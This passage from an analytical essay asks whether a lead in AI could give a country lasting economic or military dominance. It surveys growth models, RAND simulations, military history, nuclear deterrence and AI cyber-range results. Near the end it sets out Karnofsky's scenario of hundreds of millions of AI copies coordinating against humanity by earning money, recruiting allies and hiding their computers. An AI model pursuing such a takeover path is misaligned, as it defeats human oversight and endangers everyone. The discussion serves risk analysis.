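Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant that, multiplied by current output, gives the growth rate at any moment. With *k* = 0.01, a country with an output of 2 starts out growing at 2% a year, and a country with an output of 1 at 1%.

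| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 49 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |

The formula must stop being realistic before year 50, when it gives the larger country infinite output. The smaller country takes 50 years to reach size 2, where the larger one began, and then follows the same path, so it stays exactly 50 years behind. As with Kokotajlo's cars, the lead in time is constant, but the ratio of the larger country's output to the smaller's grows rapidly because 50 years of growth multiplies output by more and more.

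The calculation leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

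No country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The largest economy would still be the largest, and if output doubled every year or faster, it would recover quickly. It could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

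Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them, which is how Japan and China grew so fast. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI company might earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build robots in their existing factories, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

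Members of a bloc might also refuse to try to outgrow everyone else, for fear that part of the bloc would later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could rely on its government to prevent a split.

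Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. It might also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and economy.

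### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo disagreed that blocking diffusion would take so much effort. He told Davidson, as he had argued in 2019, that leaks and copying happen at the pace of the people involved. Engineers might need a year to take apart a new product and learn to make it. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as technology does today, it will make a century of ordinary progress in that year, and the copied product will probably be obsolete. Secrets would also be safer if AI did the research, because no human employee would know them well enough to leak them.

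Davidson asked why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, since the copier can use AI too and starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed that it wouldn't necessarily do so if both sides had equally good AI, but he was thinking of a leader whose AI was well ahead of everyone else's.

If AI makes a follower's engineers ten times as fast, they can copy a product that would normally take a year in a little over five weeks. In that time, a leader progressing 100 times as fast as usual makes about ten years' worth of ordinary progress. If the follower's engineers are also 100 times as fast, the leader makes only one year's worth before they finish, and copying works about as well as it does now. The spread of technology therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI itself spreads. A four-month lag between closed and open-weight models matters little while AI improves at a moderate pace, but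 if progress is extremely fast, the follower's engineers could lose most of their ability to keep up in that time.

Davidson came to accept that a country relying on AI six months behind the leader's might well be too slow. But he thought it could still catch up if software stopped improving rapidly while the world still had years of factory building ahead. He also expected companies such as ASML to demand a large share of the gains in return for their help, while Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could find a way around them.

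### RAND's model of two rival economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organization RAND, combines several of these effects in one model. It follows a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The leader can be ahead in the quality of its AI, which Sytsma calls Δ*x*, and in how widely its economy uses AI, Δ*z*. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so a lead of 0.2 means being about 22% ahead. After any initial advantages have faded, and if there is enough hardware, the two leads change each year by

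change in Δ*x* = λ<sub>x</sub>Δ*x* + βΔ*z*

change in Δ*z* = ρΔ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>Δ*z*

The four constants have these meanings:

- λ<sub>x</sub> is the rate at which a lead in AI quality changes by itself. It is negative if diffusion closes the lead, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.
- λ<sub>z</sub> is the equivalent rate for a lead in AI use. Sytsma always makes it negative.
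- β is how much wider use improves the leader's AI, for example by providing data and experience.
- ρ is how much better AI leads to wider use.

If λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, the leads grow whenever β × ρ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub> × λ<sub>z</sub>, because quality and use then strengthen each other faster than diffusion and imitation reduce the leads. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the leads grow whatever the other values are.

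Suppose both leads start at 0.2, λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.1. Then βρ is 0.01, which is less than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>, at 0.04. Each lead loses 20% a year to diffusion and gains 10% from the other lead, so both shrink by about 10% a year. If investment responds quickly, the leader's income per person falls from about 1.5 to 1.06 times the follower's in 20 years.

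Now suppose β and ρ are both 0.3, so their product is 0.09. Each lead still loses 20% a year but gains 30%, so both grow by about 10% a year. After 20 years the leader's income per person is about 19 times the follower's. Diffusion is just as strong as before, and the leader's AI does not directly speed up its own improvement.

A shortage of chips, data centers or electricity changes the calculation, because the leader can use AI only as widely as its hardware allows. If investment responds quickly and λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, the gap then grows if

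β × μ > λ<sub>x</sub> × (λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

Here λ<sub>h</sub> is the rate at which a hardware lead changes by itself, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into more hardware. If λ<sub>h</sub> is also −0.2 in the example that diverged, then with μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the shortage makes the gap close. With μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap grows again. Sytsma associates a μ of 0.1 with a wartime effort that spends about 10% of national income on AI infrastructure. A shortage can therefore hold the leader back at first, then protect its lead if the leader can afford to build much more than its rival.

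### How much the results depend on the ranges

Nobody knows the true values of these constants, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. Conditions favored convergence in about 21% of the simulations and a growing gap in the other 79%. In 51% of all simulations, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

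About 62 of the 79 percentage points follow directly from the range Sytsma chose for λ<sub>x</sub>. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive 62.5% of the time, and a positive value always produces a growing gap. When λ<sub>x</sub> was negative, the conditions favored convergence more than half the time.

The ranges for β and ρ also favor divergence. Sytsma drew both evenly from 0 to 1, explaining that there was no evidence to narrow them down. The chance that the product of two such numbers exceeds some value *c* is

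1 − *c* + *c* ln *c*

When λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, λ<sub>x</sub> × λ<sub>z</sub> can be at most 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108. Even at that maximum, β × ρ has about a 65% chance of being larger, and the chance is higher when diffusion is weaker. So if hardware were never scarce, at least about 65% of the draws with a negative λ<sub>x</sub> would diverge. Most of those simulations converged, which shows how much the hardware shortages mattered.

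Sytsma does not present the percentages as probabilities and says that the results are not a forecast. Comparing groups of simulations is more informative. Of the 2,024 simulations in which the gap reached 100 times, 1,942 had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. About 2,500 simulations should have had a positive value and 1,500 a negative one, so the gap reached 100 times in roughly 78% of the positive group and 5% of the negative group. In this model, wide use of AI and reinvested profits can produce a growing lead, but the gap seldom gets that large within 20 years unless AI also speeds up its own improvement and the leader keeps much of the benefit.

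That makes the upper limit of 0.50 especially important. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. The extra progress is then 3 × 1.4, or about 4.2 a year. Half of it counts toward the quality of the leader's AI, and the leader keeps a quarter of that after rivals have copied what they can. This gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. But the quarter is an assumption, and if the leader kept only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1 and λ<sub>x</sub> would be positive in about a quarter of the draws instead of nearly two-thirds.

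The model may also underestimate how well followers catch up. It keeps the strength of diffusion constant, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, some gaps that grow forever in the model would level off at a large size.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. One policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build hardware. At medium strength, it kept the gap below 100-fold in about 68% of the cases with a negative λ<sub>x</sub>, but in only 6% of those with a positive one. These figures assume that the policy works, but a follower a fifth as rich as its rival may not control anything the rival needs unless it has a company like ASML.

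### Whether AI now speeds up its own development

In Sytsma's model, AI usually has to speed up its own development to gain an enormous lead, and some evidence suggests it can already do part of that work well. In the TasteVal experiments described earlier, the best model matched the best experts' results with less than half the computing time. But those tasks came with a clear score, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. The experiments also didn't measure how much faster a company's models improve when AI does this work.

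By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process may not speed up the whole by much. The fourfold speedup that Sytsma assumes is possible only if everything AI does not accelerate, including waiting for experiments to run, takes up no more than a quarter of the original time, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI could do only half of the work instantly, research would be twice as fast. With the other assumptions unchanged, the upper limit on λ<sub>x</sub> would then be about a third as high.

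The TasteVal results make it likely that AI can already help its developers, but it may not help the leader pull away. If rivals have almost equally good AI, their research speeds up too, and λ<sub>x</sub> can stay negative however fast the whole field moves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now release leading models within weeks of one another, so none of them has yet gained a large visible lead this way. The most likely way for that to change is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research inside one company, and outsiders would be slow to notice it.

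### Human groups and AI as a group

Kokotajlo, Davidson and Sytsma all model contests between projects or countries. Davidson mostly has people in charge on both sides, and Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and leaves out loss of human control. If the gap closes in such a model, one group of people with AI has caught up with another, which doesn't show that people have kept up with AI.

In a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky said it was much easier to argue that AI systems would not race ahead of each other than that they would not, as a group, race ahead of humans. Free sharing might even make AI systems more likely to pull ahead of humans, since an improvement that one AI finds can help every other AI at once. In Kokotajlo's comparison, wind pushes two cars equally because the cars are identical. But people may be able to read all the same discoveries as AI systems and still gain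 less speed from them.

Hanson replied that even AI systems far ahead of people would have a reason not to harm humans. The systems would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and turning on humans would put those institutions at risk. This gives AI systems with different owners and goals some reason for restraint, but less if they can agree on rules that protect only each other, just as people have often respected one another's property while taking land from outsiders.

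## Whether better weapons give lasting dominance

To turn a lead in technology into lasting military dominance, the leader has to invent better weapons, build enough of them, learn to use them, defeat or deter its opponents, and then stop those opponents from catching up. Germany had the best jet fighter of 1944, but too few aircraft, too little fuel and too few trained pilots to change the course of the war. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies were better at fighting with carriers.

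If a leader had an 80% chance of success at each of the five steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all five only about a third of the time. With AI the steps may not be independent, since an AI good enough to invent weapons might also help build and use them.

### A lead of 30 years

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo tried to estimate how long a lead a country would need to take over the world. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He concludes that after industrialization began, a great power that got 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.

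He expresses this in Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score, which is roughly the chance of winning if there are no draws, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A difference of 400 points gives the stronger side about a 91% chance of winning, and a difference of 800 gives it 99%. Kokotajlo puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. He puts Germany and its allies in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance. He also estimates that if the whole of 1939 Germany had arrived in 1910, it would have been about 400 points above the entire world of that year.

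These ratings are Kokotajlo's guesses. Chess ratings come from many games between many players, but countries fight few wars and never fight countries from the past. He writes "I'm no historian", though he feels fairly confident of the claim.

The German example also shows that the ratings leave out supplies, transport and population. The Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten any army of 1910, but it imported most of its oil and still moved much of its army's equipment with horses. After winning, its 80 million people would have had to control about 1.7 billion others.

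### Warships and colonies

Kokotajlo's best evidence is from naval history. He says iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he means that one new ship could defeat the combined fleets of the old type.

That may exaggerate what one ship could do, but the advantage was real. At Hampton Roads in March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in an afternoon, and their guns could hardly damage it. But the Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night, and the next day the two fought to a draw.

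Leads between the great navies were short too. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a stronger one 13 months later. Having more ironclads did not guarantee victory. Italy had 12 at the Battle of Lissa in 1866 and lost to an Austrian fleet with seven. The naval record therefore supports Kokotajlo's view that a long lead would have been overwhelming, but no great power had such a lead over the others. He accepts this and says the few most advanced countries kept one another in check.

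Thirty years also matters less for some weapons than for others. The United States still flies B-52 bombers that it built before 1963.

European colonialism is a better test of lasting dominance, because the Europeans did get far ahead of the people they fought. The historian Daniel Headrick writes in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and over 84% in 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. But two years earlier, Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army with the help of rifles and artillery it had bought or received from Europeans, including the Italians.

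By the United Nations' count, about 750 million people still lived under colonial rule in 1945. Most of their countries became independent over the next few decades, although the colonial powers still had better weapons. France had largely beaten the rebels in Algeria on the battlefield by 1960, but it left two years later because holding the country was too expensive and lost the government too much political support. Colonial governments had always depended on local soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and ruling became expensive when enough of them stopped cooperating.

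In North America and Australia, by contrast, disease and violence killed much of the native population, and settlers took the land. Nobody has reversed those conquests. The settlers did not need native people's labor the way the British needed Indian soldiers. This makes decolonization a less reassuring precedent for AI, because a conqueror whose machines did the work of soldiers and clerks would not need the cooperation of the conquered.

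### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. American leaders did not use those years to take control of the world, and probably couldn't have.

The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and would have had to deliver them with bombers that Soviet fighters could shoot down. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime. American leaders also had little desire to start another world war. The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, even with Britain, but the Soviet Union still caught up.

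Four years is much less than 30, so this doesn't refute Kokotajlo. But it is a poor precedent for the idea that whoever gets a revolutionary weapon first will rule, because by the time the United States had enough bombs to destroy the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union had bombs too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the United States kept its numerical advantage through the 1950s and countries then turned to forces that could survive a first attack and strike back.

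### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much it costs and how much a military has to reorganize to use it. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich countries adopt it quickly and stay dominant. If it requires armed forces to change how they train, promote and fight, the established leader may adapt more slowly than a newcomer.

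Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has become much harder since the early 20th century. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and Germany had similar ships in service within about three years. Although Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of information about American aircraft, China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service only in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and relied at first on Russian engines.

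Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of computer code, and the F-22 on 1.7 million. When so many parts interact, engineers discover most of the problems by building and testing, and a rival who steals the plans doesn't get the tacit knowledge they gain this way. Davidson, in the essay for Forethought, thinks it is unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining a new robot or chip and taking it apart. He may be right, but if Gilli and Gilli are also right, a country with a copy of the device would still lack the tacit knowledge needed to reproduce it.

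AI could weaken this protection by speeding up the copier's engineers, but it would help least where they have to run physical tests, as they do with jet engines.

### Wonder weapons and slow factories

People who expect AI to break these historical patterns often have a sudden breakthrough in mind. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, might produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. He treated this as a possibility to plan for and didn't estimate how likely it was.

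Citing Horowitz's book, Mitre also told the senators that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. AI could change military balances more gradually, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them, or by favoring large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones.

The political scientist James Fearon is skeptical of wonder weapons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If an AI had a brilliant idea for coordinating drone swarms, somebody would still have to set up the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production, and the military would then have to settle thousands more about how to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whoever uses AI to make their defense industry far more efficient.

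Existing weapons programs are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first *Columbia*-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Such delays can hold back other countries as well as the leader. If a rival's AI finds a weakness in a submarine, the submarine's owner may need years to fix it.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could make weapons about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales 21–22%. Pimpale says most of this is thinking work that AI could do.

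But even if AI did all of it for nothing, the remaining 31–51%, the cost of producing what the companies sell, would stay the same, so total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales. But welding, materials and launches would not get cheaper in the same way.

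### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into world domination. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, matters most. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States, 2% as many as China, and a tiny economy. Fearon points out that it would once have been helpless against a determined major power, but its nuclear weapons now make it very hard to invade.

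He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on strength, size and skill. Between nuclear powers, war is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Great wealth from AI would therefore not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that leaders need to order a launch, or build missile defenses good enough to stop any remaining missiles.

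Destroying everything at once requires finding the submarines. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, and direct underwater drones to follow any submarines it finds. But the ocean covers well over a hundred million square miles, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy adds that their owners can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. A temporary advantage is still possible, since the United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well for part of the Cold War, when those submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

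A small failure rate is enough to ruin such an attack, because one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 90% chance of destroying ten submarines, but only about a one-in-three chance of destroying those and 100 truck-mounted launchers. At 99.9% per target, its chance of destroying all 110 targets rises to about 90%. The attacker would need to know which figure was right, and Fearon stresses that nobody can test an operation like this in advance.

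Missile defense could make up for some misses. Adding a missile is currently usually cheaper than stopping one. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defense would become cheaper than offense, and a country could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. That would still be a big change, because a richer country could then afford to outbuild its rival, but it would not make missiles a losing investment.

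The weaker country could also build more missiles, add decoys, or deliver bombs some other way. Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it worried about American missile defenses. Fearon also mentions moving submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow them.

Pimpale's scenario needs a large lead to last long enough to build thousands of satellites and interceptors. Models now spread within months, as the figures on open-weight models showed, so a lead in models alone seems unlikely to last that long, though a lead in chips and factories might. Deterrence is also less secure if AI progress becomes extremely fast, because the weaker country might not have time to respond. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus".

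Even a false belief that deterrence is failing would be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that an adversary can find a country's missiles and submarines could undermine deterrence. A frightened government might build more weapons, prepare to launch at the first warning, or attack the rival's data centers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want governments to stop assuming that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little.

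Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some others have nuclear-armed allies, but nuclear deterrence protects the rest much less. It also does little to protect territory that its owner would not risk nuclear war to keep. A country with much better AI weapons could therefore gain a lot of power without attacking another nuclear state.

### Attack and defense in cyberspace

Software weapons avoid most of the delays described above, because their owners can copy them without a factory. In December 2026, the UK's AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

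The network was well secured, and AISI had not planted a way in. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows that attacks of this kind have become cheap, but it does not show how often they would succeed against an alert security team with equally good AI.

Defenders are finding many more security flaws. Clubic's article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports over 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

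Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the reports were probably recent, but until the maintainers act on them, an attacker with similar AI could find the same flaws.

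It is less clear that a cyberattack could give anyone lasting dominance. Most of the damage is temporary, so Fearon thinks an attacker who disabled a rival's nuclear communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Militaries can also keep their most important systems off outside networks. If each side has probably hacked the other, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. The danger is greater if one side can find all the intruders in its own systems while disabling its rival's.

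### AI systems that act for themselves

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the research and grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that fight for themselves rather than for states. He argues that they could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, they could earn money, recruit human allies, and set up their own computers somewhere people could not easily reach. They could then develop weapons or take control of existing ones.

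Running 300 million copies is unaffordable at today's prices. At the rate implied by a $5 million Navier–Stokes run, they would cost about $15 trillion a year. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, they would cost about $90 billion a year after two years, which a very large company could afford. The company would still need enough chips, and the copies would have to share a goal and avoid detection while they prepared.

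Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI systems acting independently, and he says he has no considered view on them. A government can threaten another country's cities, but an AI has none. People could threaten the data centers and electricity supply it needs, but many of these are in the countries that would make the threat. A nuclear war would also destroy the industry an AI depends on, which gives the AI a reason for caution until it can maintain its own computers and power supply.

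The usual reply is that people decide which weapons AI may use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what it needs for its job. An AI that designs missile parts does not need the ability to launch missiles. However, they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

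The reply is strongest against an AI that would need permission to get weapons. It is weaker against one that can break into computers or pay people to help it. Governments may also give AI weapons because they fear falling behind.

### What militaries and governments have agreed

Governments automated parts of nuclear war long before modern AI. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to look for signs of a nuclear attack and, if the military leadership did not respond, give local commanders the authority to launch. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

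Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer might trust an AI too much to do the same. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their weapons would survive an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. So a growing AI lead could push the trailing country to give AI more control.

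Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernizing its nuclear command and warning systems. Those systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and AI could change how they check information and present it to people. A person could still make the final decision, but would base it on information selected by an AI.

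France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control such decisions. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

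Formal arms control is weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

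The United States is moving toward more autonomy in other weapons. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the Pentagon wants a new command for its drone forces to begin operating by October 2027. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

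In November, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding.
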